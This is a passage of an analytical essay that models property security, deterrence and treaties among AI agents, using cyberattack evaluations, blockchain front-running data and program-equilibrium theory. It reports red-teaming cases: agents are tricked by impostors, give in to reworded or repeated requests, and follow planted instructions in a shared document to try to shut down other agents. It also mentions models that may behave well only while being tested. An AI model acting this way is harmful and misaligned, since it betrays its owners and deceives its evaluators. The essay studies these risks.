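| 0.5 | 50 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 2 | 12.5 | 19 | 25 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 5 | 5 | 2.5 |

The two sides' combined spending peaks at about 56 when θ is 2/3 and falls to about 7 when θ is 10. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) finds a similar pattern in a model where two states choose their arms and decide whether to attack. Welfare is highest when defence has a large advantage, but it follows a U-shape as the advantage shifts to attackers, so it can be higher when attackers have a large advantage than when they have a moderate one.

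That is little comfort to a holder who keeps 5% of an asset. The simplified version also assumes the asset already exists. Few people would build a data centre to keep 5% of it, so at high θ the main loss would probably be the assets that people choose not to create.

### Where the original model differs

In Grossman and Kim's model, both parties own property, and each can fortify its own and attack the other's. Higashi (2012) sets out and extends this model in *領有権をめぐる紛争と生産性格差* (roughly, "Territorial disputes and productivity gaps"). Both parties fortify first and attack second, and any resources they don't use for either go into production. The limit is still θ = 1/2 if the parties are equally productive and attacks destroy nothing.

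Grossman and Kim also allow attacks to destroy some of what the attacker seizes. If a fraction φ of the seized goods survives, the holder chooses full security when

θ ≤ 1/(2φ)

In *The Social Benefit of War*, Hoffmann (2007) derives the same limit in a related model. If an attack destroys half of what it takes, full security is worthwhile up to θ = 1. In this respect, money is harder to protect than a data centre, because a fight is more likely to damage the data centre.

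Higashi's extension lets the two sides differ in productivity. Write β₁ for what the holder could make with one unit of resources and β₂ for what the attacker could make. If attacks destroy nothing, the condition for full security becomes

θ × β₁/β₂ ≤ 1/2

Suppose θ is 0.4, which would normally be low enough to deter an attack. If the attacker is half as productive as the holder, the left side rises to 0.8 and the holder keeps only 62.5% of the asset. This is again an effect of opportunity cost, since a less productive attacker gives up less by attacking. No defense within the holder's means will therefore stop someone who attacks from a hijacked machine and has no better use for it.

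Hoffmann uses the same distinction between attack and defence to question whether armed settlements last. In Garfinkel and Skaperdas's models, a settlement is final. Hoffmann points out that both sides still have the arms they bargained with and could use them the next day to seize each other's share, so each needs enough arms to defend its own.

Suppose two sides dispute a prize of 100, θ is 0.4 and a war would leave 90 of the prize. By Hoffmann's formulas, each side spends 33.5 on arms and settles for 50, a gain of 16.5. If they fought instead, each would spend 22.5 and win 45 on average, a gain of 22.5. With this θ, both do better by fighting whenever more than three-quarters of the prize would survive. The result depends on the assumption that a war uses up both sides' arms and leaves nothing to dispute, but an agent that can restart from a backup might well dispute the outcome.

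### Walls that come first and last

An asset is harder to defend when the holder can't fortify it before the attacker chooses what to do. *The Creation of Effective Property Rights* (Grossman, 2001) shows that property is never fully secure if the two sides choose attack and defence at the same time. In the simplified version, each side then spends θV/(1 + θ)² and the holder keeps the share 1/(1 + θ). With V = 100 and θ = 0.4, the holder spends 20, keeps 71 and has 51 left, compared with 60 if it fortifies first. Fortifying first can deter an attack because the attacker sees the defences before choosing, which it can't do when both sides choose at once.

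For software, this means that attackers must be able to tell that a target is well defended, and its defences must last. Grossman's 2004 paper lists obsolete fortifications among the reasons that states may fail to settle peacefully. At θ = 0.4, the wall around an asset worth 100 costs 40 to build. If a tenth of the wall becomes obsolete each year, upkeep costs 4 a year. If attackers find a way around all of it each year, upkeep costs 40. If the asset earns 10 a year, that covers the first upkeep cost but not the second, even though θ is the same.

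Some holders may choose to tolerate theft for a while. *Predation and Accumulation* (Grossman and Kim, 1995) models two families over many generations, one of which may prey on the other. While the predators are poor compared with their prey, the prey tolerate them because deterrence would cost more than the losses. The predators then grow richer and the prey's property becomes less secure, until a later generation of the prey pays for deterrence. With AI agents, this could happen quickly if thieves spent what they stole on running more copies of the agents.

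### When an attempt costs almost nothing

Plenty of property is safe only because stealing it isn't worth the trouble. Grossman's 2001 paper includes this as a fixed cost of attacking. Call it F, and think of it as the cost of finding a target and learning how its systems work. In the simplified version, attack then stops when

h ≥ θV(1 − √(F/V))²

An asset worth less than F needs no defence. Full security can be possible even when θ is high. For example, with V = 100, θ = 2 and F = 25, spending 50 on defence keeps attackers out. The holder will spend it, because that leaves 50 instead of the 12.5 in the table.

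If F falls to 1, the same protection costs 162, more than the asset is worth, so the holder goes back to spending 12.5 and losing three-quarters of the asset. The holder switches once F drops below about 11. Cheaper attempts can therefore make secure property insecure even if attackers get no better at breaching defenses.

Large fixed costs plausibly explain much of the safety of small firms with old software, though Grossman doubted that such costs were common enough to explain all the world's secure property. AI seems to be reducing them quickly.

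### How well AI agents attack

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI reported that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI then built harder networks and named the hardest one Zero Energy. According to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Zero Energy's designers planned for likely threats, had the security design reviewed and left no deliberate way in.

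AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run without human help, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing.

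McGuire (2002) argues in *Property distribution and configurations of sovereign states* that a country stays independent only if conquering it would cost more than any aggressor can afford, or more than the country is worth. At $50 a break-in, almost anyone can afford to attack a company, so its safety depends on whether it is worth robbing.

A rough calculation suggests that θ could be far above 1/2 in this test. Twelve successes in a row are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%, so the holder keeps at most 22% on average. If a typical run costs $200 and the network's defences cost $20,000 (both figures are illustrative), θ would have to be above 350.

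Real companies should do better than this. The test left out the people and systems that notice and interrupt break-ins, which account for much of a company's security spending. A setup error also gave the model a head start, and AISI switched off the safeguards that are meant to stop the public versions from helping with attacks.

θ also varies with the target. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests of whether models could find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, against 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39% of the hard ones, against 17%. Neither model solved any in the top tier.

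Defenders have traditionally had their largest advantage in cryptography. A slightly longer key takes its owner almost no extra effort and can multiply an attacker's work many times over, so θ is close to zero as long as the mathematics has no exploitable weakness. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They withheld the methods and said that the public faced no immediate threat and that newer US standards were unaffected. A defence can therefore seem nearly perfect for decades and then lose much of its value for all its users at once.

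### Fixes that everyone can copy

Software defenders have one advantage over the owners of castles, which is that some of their walls can be copied. After someone repairs a flaw in a widely used program, giving the repair to another million users costs almost nothing. Grossman's 2001 paper has a term that fits this case, though he meant it for laws and social norms. It adds a fixed amount, ρ, to what each holder spends on defence, so that attack stops when

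h + ρ ≥ θV

A high θ need not make property insecure if defences can be copied. Suppose a million owners each have an asset worth $10,000, and θ is 2. Full security would cost each owner $20,000, so each spends $1,250 and loses three-quarters of the asset. If a $10 million repair programme then gives every owner as much protection as $20,000 of their own spending would, it secures all the assets at a cost of $10 per owner.

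Small shared fixes may not improve security. If ρ is $500, each owner cuts their own spending from $1,250 to $750, and thieves take as much as before. Owners start to keep more of their assets only when ρ passes $1,250.

AI agents are already producing defences of this kind. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had written machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. A proof is the strongest kind of defence because an attacker can't get past it by spending more. But it covers only the properties someone chose to prove, so a proof that a program can't crash in a certain way doesn't stop an attacker who has the administrator's password.

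Developers are also fixing software flaws much faster. In Martin's *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026), the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) describes big technology companies fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The project that maintains the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that many servers use, had patched more than a thousand flaws in the previous month.

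One scare that autumn showed how little time defenders can have to install a fix before attacks begin. On October 21, the developers of PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that researchers had found with AI. Five days later, SC Media UK reported successful attacks on a researcher's decoy servers but no mass exploitation.

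Attackers can copy their work too. A method that works against one copy of a program will probably work against every other copy until users install a fix. Although patches are free, installing them costs money, because someone has to check that they don't break anything and perhaps take a service offline. Each owner also has to pay to manage passwords, keep settings safe and watch for intruders.

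Attackers are getting in through lapses in these ordinary chores. Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) mentions AI models that reached real-world systems during security tests over the summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. In the same article, the NCSC's Dave Chismon argues that AI favors attackers for now because defenders can't use it as freely. This seems plausible, since an attacker whose agent damages someone else's network can move on to another, but a company has to be more careful with its own.

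As late as November 3, experts had seen no rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly found flaws. Three weeks later, Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026) reported that the NCSC had seen a marked increase in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency said that attackers were faster, more persistent and spent less, but that the weaknesses they exploited were not new. This looks more like a fall in F than a rise in θ against well-maintained systems.

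The NCSC took the Zero Energy result more seriously. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), it says frontier models change the calculation of risk for all organisations. If ordinary attackers get models this good, even well-maintained systems will need people or software that can respond during an attack.

### Agents that can be talked out of assets

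An AI agent that looks after money or data is part of what protects them, and may be the weakest part. A thief who can persuade the agent to hand something over does not need to hack any software.

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira and colleagues (2026) gave six agents email accounts, file storage and full control of a computer, and told them to help any researcher who asked. Over two weeks, 20 researchers made ordinary requests or tried to trick the agents. The study's website lists ten security failures and six cases in which the agents behaved safely.

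In the worst failure, someone pretended to be an agent's owner in a conversation where the agent had no earlier messages to compare, and the agent handed over complete control. Another agent refused a researcher's request for emails containing bank and medical details, then sent them when the researcher reworded the request. None of the cases involved stolen money.

The agents also resisted some attacks. The one that fell for the impostor rejected more than 14 attempts to slip it hidden instructions. Two others saw through someone who posed as their owner and claimed that the real owner's account was compromised, although their way of checking was circular. Another time, an agent noticed that a researcher had made the same suspicious request to it and a second agent. It warned the second agent, and the two agreed on a more cautious policy without anyone asking them to.

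An agent that refuses an improper request may still agree if it is asked repeatedly. The agent that fell for the impostor also refused a different researcher more than 12 times before giving in to emotional pressure. If an agent refuses 99% of improper requests and each attempt is independent, someone has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a more than 99% chance in 500. A human con artist would get bored or run out of plausible stories, but another AI agent could keep going for the price of the tokens. Real attempts aren't independent, though, and an agent that remembers earlier ones can become suspicious or stop replying.

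Better models should fix some of these weaknesses. A developer that trains a model to recognise impostors can give the improvement to every agent that runs on it, much like a software patch. Shapira and colleagues think other failures come from how people set the agents up. For example, one agent tried to shut down other agents after following instructions in a shared document that another person had quietly changed. The researchers say no improvement in the model will stop an agent from trusting a document that someone else controls.

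Owners have to protect each agent from manipulation separately, by deciding which documents it may trust and what it may do without approval. They can also limit the possible loss. If a bank caps an agent's spending at $100 a day, a thief who manipulates the agent can steal no more than that each day.

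## Fast raids, attribution and retaliation

An agent that could get past a victim's defences may still hold back for fear of retaliation. The disarmament treaties described earlier relied on this fear and on the assumption that victims always know who cheated, but the victim of a software raid often can't tell who carried it out.

### When a threat deters

To punish a raid, the victim has to notice it, identify the raider and reach something that the raider values. Write g for what the raider gains, q for the chance that the victim notices the raid and blames the right party, and L for the loss the victim can then inflict. The threat of retaliation deters the raid if

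qL ≥ g

If a raider gains 100 from a raid (g) and loses 150 when the victim retaliates (L), the chance that the victim notices the raid and correctly identifies the raider (q) must be at least two-thirds to deter the raid. This is harder than it sounds because q is the product of two chances. A victim that notices 80% of raids and correctly identifies the raider in 80% of those cases has a q of 64%, so the raider expects to lose 96 and still comes out ahead.

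The condition also assumes that peaceful agents go unpunished. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, show that deterrence depends on how much an attack raises the attacker's chance of facing retaliation. If an agent has a 10% chance of being punished even if it doesn't attack, q has to reach 77% in this example.

For software, L is often the weak point. An agent can open an account with $5 in it, raid someone, forward the proceeds and abandon the account. Even if the victim traces every raid to the right account, it can inflict a loss of only $5. If the raid came from a hijacked machine, wrecking the machine mostly hurts its owner, who had nothing to do with the raid. To inflict a larger loss, the victim has to find an operator with assets, perhaps through the courts, unless the account itself holds something worth losing, such as a posted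 bond.

### What speed changes

When punishment comes within a day, impatience hardly weakens it, because δ over so short a time is almost 1.

But a program can do a lot in a day. If a raider can move half of its remaining money out of reach every minute, a victim that responds after ten minutes finds only 0.1% of it left. Delay then weakens the threat by shrinking L, even though it barely changes δ.

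A raid that ends before anyone notices also gives the victim less reason to respond. Baliga and colleagues mention that retaliation can disrupt an attack in progress, build a reputation that prevents later attacks, or satisfy a taste for vengeance. It can't disrupt a raid that is already over. An agent with no taste for vengeance would then retaliate only to build a reputation, which would do little for it if it will never deal with the same parties again.

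Speed can also reward whoever strikes first. Grossman's 2004 paper on territorial disputes works out how large this advantage can be before an unfortified peace breaks down. Suppose two parties have split a prize of 100 equally, and one of them breaks the agreement and attacks. The other can counterattack, but each unit it spends has only c times the effect of a unit of attack. In equilibrium both spend the same amount, so the attacker wins with probability 1/(1 + c). After paying for the attack, it expects

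100/(1 + c)²

Keeping the peace is worth 50. Attacking is worth 25 if counterattacks are as effective as attacks (c = 1), but 69 if c = 0.2. The agreement holds only if c is at least √2 − 1, or about 0.41.

An attack that takes the victim's servers offline lowers c, as does requiring the victim's agent to wait for a person to approve its response. Hidden backups and spare computing power raise c. Even a high average c doesn't guarantee a division of the prize that both sides prefer to attacking. If one side's counterattacks have a c of 0.2 and the other's have 0.7, the side facing the weaker counterattacks can expect 69 from attacking and the other can expect 35. These add up to 104, which is more than the whole prize, so no division can give both sides as much as they expect from attacking.

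Fast recovery, by contrast, can help preserve peace. Grossman finds that an unfortified peace, like the disarmament treaties, can last if the loser can soon rearm and fight again, even if it can't counterattack immediately. But the loser would still have to know who attacked it.

### Blaming the wrong party

Baliga and colleagues distinguish three kinds of error and give real cases of each. One is failing to detect an attack. While the Stuxnet worm was damaging Iran's centrifuges, the Iranians blamed faulty parts, bad engineering or sabotage by their own people. Another is a false alarm. In 2018, the Democratic National Committee told the FBI about an apparent Russian attempt to hack its voter database, but the Michigan Democratic Party had hired the hackers to simulate such an attack.

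The most dangerous error is to blame the wrong attacker. In 1998, the United States initially blamed Iraq for break-ins at military computers and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to come from. The culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

A victim that fears such mistakes will retaliate only when it is fairly sure who attacked. Suppose it gains 30 by retaliating but loses 100 if it hits an innocent party. It should retaliate only if it is at least 70% sure. With two equally likely suspects, the evidence must be at least 2.3 times as likely if the accused did it as if the other suspect did. With 1,000 equally likely suspects, it must be about 2,300 times as likely.

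Agents that can be copied cheaply could make raiders harder to identify if the copies work for many owners. Investigators trace an attack by looking at its targets, its origin and the style of its code. Agents that run on the same model would probably write similar code, so the style might reveal the model but not who gave the order.

An aggressive raider also protects other raiders from retaliation. Suppose a victim has two suspects and no evidence pointing to either, but one raids four times as often as the other. The victim is then 80% sure that any given raid came from the aggressive one and retaliates against it every time. The quieter one can raid without being punished, so it has reason to raid more. In Baliga and colleagues' model, if any one attacker becomes more aggressive, all of them attack at least as often as before. Wolitzky told MIT News that a habit of retaliating against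 Russia and China after every cyberattack would give North Korea and Iran impunity.

Better evidence doesn't always help. In one of the paper's examples, scaled to the numbers used here, a raider gains 50 from a raid and loses 150 if the victim retaliates. The victim retaliates only if it is at least 50% sure that the raider attacked. An alarm goes off after three-quarters of raids and in a quarter of cases without a raid. In equilibrium, the raider attacks at a quarter of its opportunities and the victim retaliates after two-thirds of alarms.

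The victim then learns to recognise a snippet of code that only this raider uses, and finds it after a quarter of raids. When an alarm goes off and the snippet is missing, a false alarm now seems more likely, so the victim retaliates after only a third of those alarms. The raider responds by taking a third of its opportunities to raid, up from a quarter.

In the model, deterrence always gets stronger when a potential victim has fewer false alarms, detects more attacks and the new evidence clearly identifies the culprit, or gains a more destructive way to retaliate. Gaining a milder way to retaliate can weaken deterrence, because the victim may be tempted to use it instead of a stronger one.

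A defender also does better if it can commit in advance to a policy of retaliation, which makes every attacker attack less often. The best policy varies in harshness and may call for less retaliation when the evidence is ambiguous. A program could apply such a policy without backing down, but a badly written one would repeat the same mistake very quickly.

A threat of retaliation can only deter attackers who know about it. *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) finds that a defender can sometimes deter an attacker by signalling its power to retaliate, even if the attacker can't verify the signal.

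### Bots that front-run trades

Specialised trading bots have been taking from other traders on blockchains for years. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together, adding transactions in batches called blocks. The bots are not AI agents as defined here, but they act fast, use disposable accounts and mostly work beyond the reach of any authority.

Their best-known method is the sandwich attack. A bot learns that someone is about to buy a token and buys it first, which pushes up the price. The victim pays more, and the bot sells at the higher price. *The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Re-Ordering* (2025) describes an attack on the Ethereum blockchain on May 10, 2025. A bot bought 319 million RATO tokens just before a trader spent 0.83 ether, Ethereum's currency, on the same token. The trader received 157 million tokens instead of 167 million, and the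 bot sold its tokens for a gain of about $128.

Blockchains have tried to stop this by hiding pending trades or restricting how bots can jump the queue. Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues (2026), in *No Place to Hide*, counted the attacks that got through on six blockchains between July 2023 and June 2026. (Monad started only in November 2025.)

| Blockchain | How it protects pending trades | Attacks | Bots | Net profit |
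|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solana | Sends them only to the next few block producers | 28.0 million | 8,631 | $345.2 million |
| Tron | Shows them publicly but processes them in order of arrival | 38,567 | 12 | $642,542 |
| Ethereum | Lets users send them through private channels | 30,607 | 7 | $254,566 |
| Base | Sends them to one operator, which keeps them hidden | 1,889 | 4 | $2,416 |
| Arbitrum | Much as on Base | 0 | 0 | $0 |
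| Monad | Much as on Solana | 0 | 0 | $0 |

Hiding trades helps. On Ethereum, 195 bots made about 1.8 million attacks on publicly visible trades over the same period. *How to Serve Your Sandwich?* (2026) studied networks that hide pending trades and found that the typical apparent sandwich lost money, and that most apparent sandwiches were probably not real attacks.

Others can predict a trader's hidden trades if they follow a regular pattern. On Base, three accounts swapped similar amounts of one token for another roughly every two minutes, more than 230 times. A bot worked out the pattern and placed its own trades around theirs, apparently without seeing them in advance. AI agents that follow fixed routines would be exposed in the same way.

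### What the race costs

Bots pay fees to get their trades into a block, and these fees rise with competition. Ethereum occasionally discards a block after broadcasting it, which exposes any private trades inside to attack by bots. Heimbach and colleagues found that few bots noticed the exposed trades when they never appeared individually in the public queue. Attackers then paid 11% of their gross profit in fees, and the median attack netted $37. When the trades did appear in the queue, many more bots could compete for them. Fees were 76% of gross profit, and the median attack netted one cent.

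This fits the contest model, in which four evenly matched claimants would together spend 75% of the value of a fixed prize at m = 1. However, much of the money goes to block producers, so it isn't all wasted.

Pahari, Messias and Ferreira Torres (2026), in *There Will Be Spam*, measured a cost closer to pure waste: nearly 1.4 billion transactions whose only effect on the ledger was to pay fees. These made up 24% of all transactions on the Optimism network and 37% on the Base network between September 2023 and July 2025. Most came from bots probing for price gaps or for loans whose collateral had fallen below the required level. On Base, this probing accounted for about a quarter of all traffic. It lost money on average once the fees for failed attempts were included.

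The race can also threaten the ledger. *SoK* (2026), a survey of these practices, describes attacks in which block producers rewrite past blocks to capture gains they missed. Heimbach and colleagues couldn't tell whether anyone had caused Ethereum's discarded blocks on purpose.

### How the bots responded to new rules

Solana changed its rules several times. Until March 2024, a service run by the company Jito let bots see some trades up to 200 milliseconds before the trades went to a block producer. After Jito closed it, organisations that direct money to block producers stopped directing it to producers they suspected of helping attackers. The table shows averages for each period. "Suspect producers" are those whose blocks contained more than 1.5 times their expected share of attacks.

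| Start of period | Attacks per day | Share in suspect producers' blocks | Share spread over several blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023, preview service open | 9,000 | 50% | 39% |
| March 2024, service closed | 28,000 | 7% | 13% |
| June 2024, first bans | 46,000 | 16% | 15% |
| February 2025, more bans | 26,000 | 9% | 79% |
| October 2025, more bans | 20,000 | 2% | 96% |

Attacks rose steeply over the period covered by the first average, reaching about 125,000 a day just before the service closed. They then fell sharply but recovered within months. The later bans seem to have worked on the block producers, who had long-lived identities and income to lose. The bots found other ways to learn about trades, and they spread their attacks over several blocks. Some also began to buy with one account and sell with another, which makes an attack harder to recognise.

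By 2025, the victims were concentrated among users of a few trading apps. Users of one app, Axiom, made up 41% of victims in the second quarter of that year. Axiom had marked almost all of their trades with a flag meant to prevent front-running, but the flag works on only one of the routes a trade can take to a block producer.

According to Blockworks' *Solana sandwich attacks ‘way down’*, Max Resnick of Anza, a company that develops Solana's software, attributes the decline in attacks more to better code, which shows each trade to fewer block producers, than to the bans. The article also notes that banned attackers may be able to return under another identity.

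Tron processes trades in order of arrival, so bots can't pay to go first and instead race to get there faster. Tron says this rule blocks about 98% of front-running and that the remaining bots mostly fail, but Heimbach and colleagues found 12 bots that succeeded in 74% to 96% of their attempts.

On a public ledger, anyone can find these attacks afterwards and see which accounts made them. Heimbach and colleagues traced all seven Ethereum bots to a single operator from similarities in their code and records of who had set them up. Deterrence fails here because nobody can easily penalize the operator, so L is close to zero even when q is high.

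### Identities worth keeping

If agents had identifiers that were costly to replace, L would be higher. Registering each agent to a person or company would also raise q, since a victim that identified the agent would know whom to pursue.

A good record can also make an identity worth keeping. Suppose it earns an agent an extra $1 a day. At an interest rate of 10% a year, that income is worth about $3,800 if it lasts forever. If there is a 1% chance each day that the owner retires the agent and its record with it, the value falls to about $97. Attaching the record to the owner would preserve most of the $3,800, because the owner's next agent would inherit the record.

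A good record is worth something only if others treat newcomers worse. If a new agent earns $1 a day less than an established one for its first 100 days, abandoning an identity costs about $100. But every honest newcomer also pays that $100, which is a lot for an agent that exists only for a single task.

Identifiers also have to be hard to forge or steal. Baliga and colleagues find that attackers are more likely to imitate rivals who are easy to identify, because the victim will readily believe the false evidence. They also find that attackers are more likely to imitate rivals already known for attacking. US authorities say that Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. An agent with a well-known identifier could be an attractive disguise for a raider that stole its credentials.

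Blockchain markets had adopted simple versions of these ideas by 2026. Axiom, for example, offers a setting that sends trades only to approved block producers. On Ethereum, a service called Blink shows pending trades in full to approved bots. These bots may profit by trading immediately after a user, who gets part of the proceeds, but they may not carry out sandwich attacks.

Approval has not kept these trades safe. From August 2025, Heimbach and colleagues linked 17,889 sandwich victims to services of this kind, and 86% of them appeared in Blink's data. The trades could have leaked elsewhere, so this doesn't prove that an approved bot was responsible. But an approved bot could cheat without it showing on its own record, by passing trade information to an account with no visible connection to it.

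## Agreements enforced by code

In the baseline model, two parties each end up with 50, but each could have kept 100 if neither had armed. They waste the difference because neither can commit to staying unarmed. Repeated dealings can sometimes sustain a treaty, and a court can enforce one within its jurisdiction. A party can also let a program decide whether to arm, after the other side has read the program.

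### Programs that read each other

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the other's source code and then acts. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different program.

Take the baseline with R = 100 and m = 1, and suppose both parties submit this program:

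*If the other program is identical to this one, hold no arms. Otherwise, hold 50 units.*

The two texts match, so both parties disarm and keep 100 each. If party 1 submits anything else, party 2's program arms with 50 units. Party 1's best reply is then to arm with 50 units too, which leaves it with an income of 50. Party 1 would lose half its income by cheating, so the treaty holds even in a single round between parties with no patience. Unlike in the ordinary game, party 1 can't arm without changing what party 2 does, because it would have to submit a different program, which party 2's program will read.

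Disarmament isn't the only equilibrium. Two programs that always hold 50 units, whatever they read, are also best replies to each other.

Matching texts are also fragile, since renaming a variable would restart the arms race. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) analyse a more robust program, DupocBot ("Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation"), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. Applied to arms, it searches for a mathematical proof, up to a set length, that the other program will hold no arms against it. It disarms if it finds one and otherwise holds 50 units. Nobody can exploit it, because its proof system proves only true statements.

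Two DupocBots can both disarm, even though each does so only if it can prove that the other will. This follows from a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Roughly, if a system can prove that a statement would be true if it had a proof, then it can prove the statement. "Both programs disarm" is such a statement, because a short enough proof of it would lead both programs to disarm. They therefore find a proof of it if the length limit is generous enough.

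The default matters a great deal. A more trusting program would disarm unless it could prove that the other will arm. Duclaux and colleagues proved that DupocBot exploits this program at every length limit. In the baseline, DupocBot would hold 50 units and take the whole pot of 150.

They also simulated populations of eight kinds of program playing a prisoner's dilemma, in which the programs that earned more became more common. When the programs could read each other fully, every simulated population ended up cooperating, though only about 96% did under a different assumption about an unsolved problem in logic. In the earlier example of lightly and heavily armed agents, the heavily armed took over because nobody could tell the two types apart before meeting them.

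### When the code is hard to read

Now suppose party 2's program detects a change in party 1's program only with probability d. Party 1 has to choose its arms without knowing whether party 2 will notice. If it builds 25 units, it takes the whole pot of 175 when party 2 misses the change, and expects about 42 when party 2 notices and arms. The treaty holds if d is at least 9/16 (about 56%). At that threshold, building 25 units is the best way to cheat, and its expected payoff is 100, the same as for complying.

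Duclaux and colleagues found a sharp threshold too. They measured transparency as the share of a program's uncertainty about its opponent's identity that a signal removes. When programs needed to be 80% confident before cooperating, no programs cooperated at 47% transparency and every simulated population cooperated at 48%. Programs that needed only 50% confidence started cooperating at 14%, and those that required certainty needed full transparency. The exact numbers depend on the eight toy programs. A more general result is that visibility achieves nothing if each side can change what its program does without changing what the other side sees.

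Language models come close to that case. A developer could publish a model's weights, but the other side couldn't work out the model's behaviour from billions of numbers the way it could from ten lines of code. It could test the model instead, but a model that can recognise a test may behave well during it and differently afterwards.

A more promising approach is for the agent to write a short program and give it control of the assets. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested how well language models read such programs. The models had to predict whether each of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% of the time after every name in the code was scrambled. Newer models would presumably do better. But average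 accuracy overstates the protection, because a cheat will write the kind of program that models misread.

In a second experiment, agents built on the Kimi K2 model wrote programs to play against each other. The experiment had ten runs of ten rounds, and before each new round an agent could see its opponent's previous program. The researchers told some agents to maximise their score, some to do so without deception and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents wrote code designed to mislead their opponents but did not substantially outperform them. Agents of every type generally earned most against the cooperative ones, which suggests moderate exploitation.

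The programs read their opponents' code most in the first round. After that, they read it much less and relied on how the opponent had behaved. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then worked out which types would spread if higher earners multiplied. In the prisoner's dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over. In a harder coin-collecting game, the plain score-maximisers displaced both.

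*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) recounts that in a 2013 tournament of programs that could read each other's code, analysing code proved so fragile that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. The paper instead writes strategies in ordinary prose and has a language model interpret them. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) likewise replaces formal proofs with a language model's reading of the opponent's code. Using a language model makes more agreements possible, but its interpretation isn't a proof and can be wrong, and an opponent might write text to manipulate the model.

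Reading the other party's published code is also pointless if they run something else. Hardware attestation partly solves this. A processor with this feature holds a secret key and uses it to sign a fingerprint of the program it has loaded. Whoever is checking verifies the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the published code. This shows which program is running, but not what a complicated program will do. Attestation also relies on the chip keeping its key secret, and researchers have extracted such keys before.

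Attestation also covers only the machines a party declares. Under full disarmament, a party that hides 10 units of arms takes the whole pot of 190, a gain of 90. If the treaty lets both sides openly hold 10 units, a party with another 10 hidden has twice its rival's arms and expects about 113, a gain of only 23. Treaties that permit a few arms are therefore more robust to hidden machines.

### Posting a bond

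Cheating is also less attractive to a party that has already handed over money it stands to lose. A smart contract, a program on a blockchain that anyone can inspect, can hold this money and pay it out by fixed rules.

Suppose both parties promise to hold no arms, and each locks a bond B in a contract that confiscates it if that party cheats. In the baseline with R = 100, a cheat gains up to 100. If the chance of detecting it is d, the bond deters cheating when dB ≥ 100, or

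B ≥ 100/d

A treaty that permits some arms needs a smaller bond. If each party may hold g units and m = 1, the most that a cheat can gain is

100 + 2g − 2√(200g)

and dividing this by d gives the bond. The table shows the results.

| Arms allowed (g) | Each party keeps | Gain from cheating | Bond at d = 90% | Bond at d = 50% | Bond at d = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 111 | 200 | 1,000 |
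| 10 | 90 | 31 | 34 | 61 | 306 |
| 20 | 80 | 14 | 15 | 27 | 135 |
| 30 | 70 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 51 |

When cheating is hard to detect, the parties may only be able to afford a looser treaty. For example, if the chance of detection (d) is 50%, an agent with 70 units in savings can join the 10-unit treaty but not the treaty that bans all arms.

An honest party gets its bond back, so the cost is losing the use of the money in the meantime. If a round lasts a year and the interest rate is 10%, locking up 200 units costs 20, which is less than the 50 that each party loses in the arms race. A bond also works on an agent that won't exist next week, provided it cares about the money. It works less well on agents with no money, which often have the most reason to arm.

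False alarms make bonds more expensive. If the contract also confiscates an honest party's bond with probability f, the bond has to be at least 100/(d − f). With d = 90% and f = 10%, that comes to 125, and an honest party loses 12.5 units per round on average. If the confiscated money goes to the other party, that party can profit by faking evidence. Destroying the money avoids this but leaves a real victim uncompensated.

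### What a contract can check

All of this depends on d, and a smart contract can't do much to raise it. The contract can check whether an account on its own blockchain has made a payment, but not whether a data centre was used overnight to design drugs or to look for security holes in a rival's software. Somebody has to report that, and a cheat who stands to gain 100 could offer the reporter almost as much to keep quiet.

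It is also hard to say what counts as arms, because the processors that run agents, unlike tanks, can be used for production as well as attack. Even a single activity can serve either purpose. An agent that finds a flaw in widely used software helps defend everyone if it reports the flaw, but gains a weapon if it doesn't. A cap on computing power would limit attacks, but it would also limit the production that the treaty was meant to protect.

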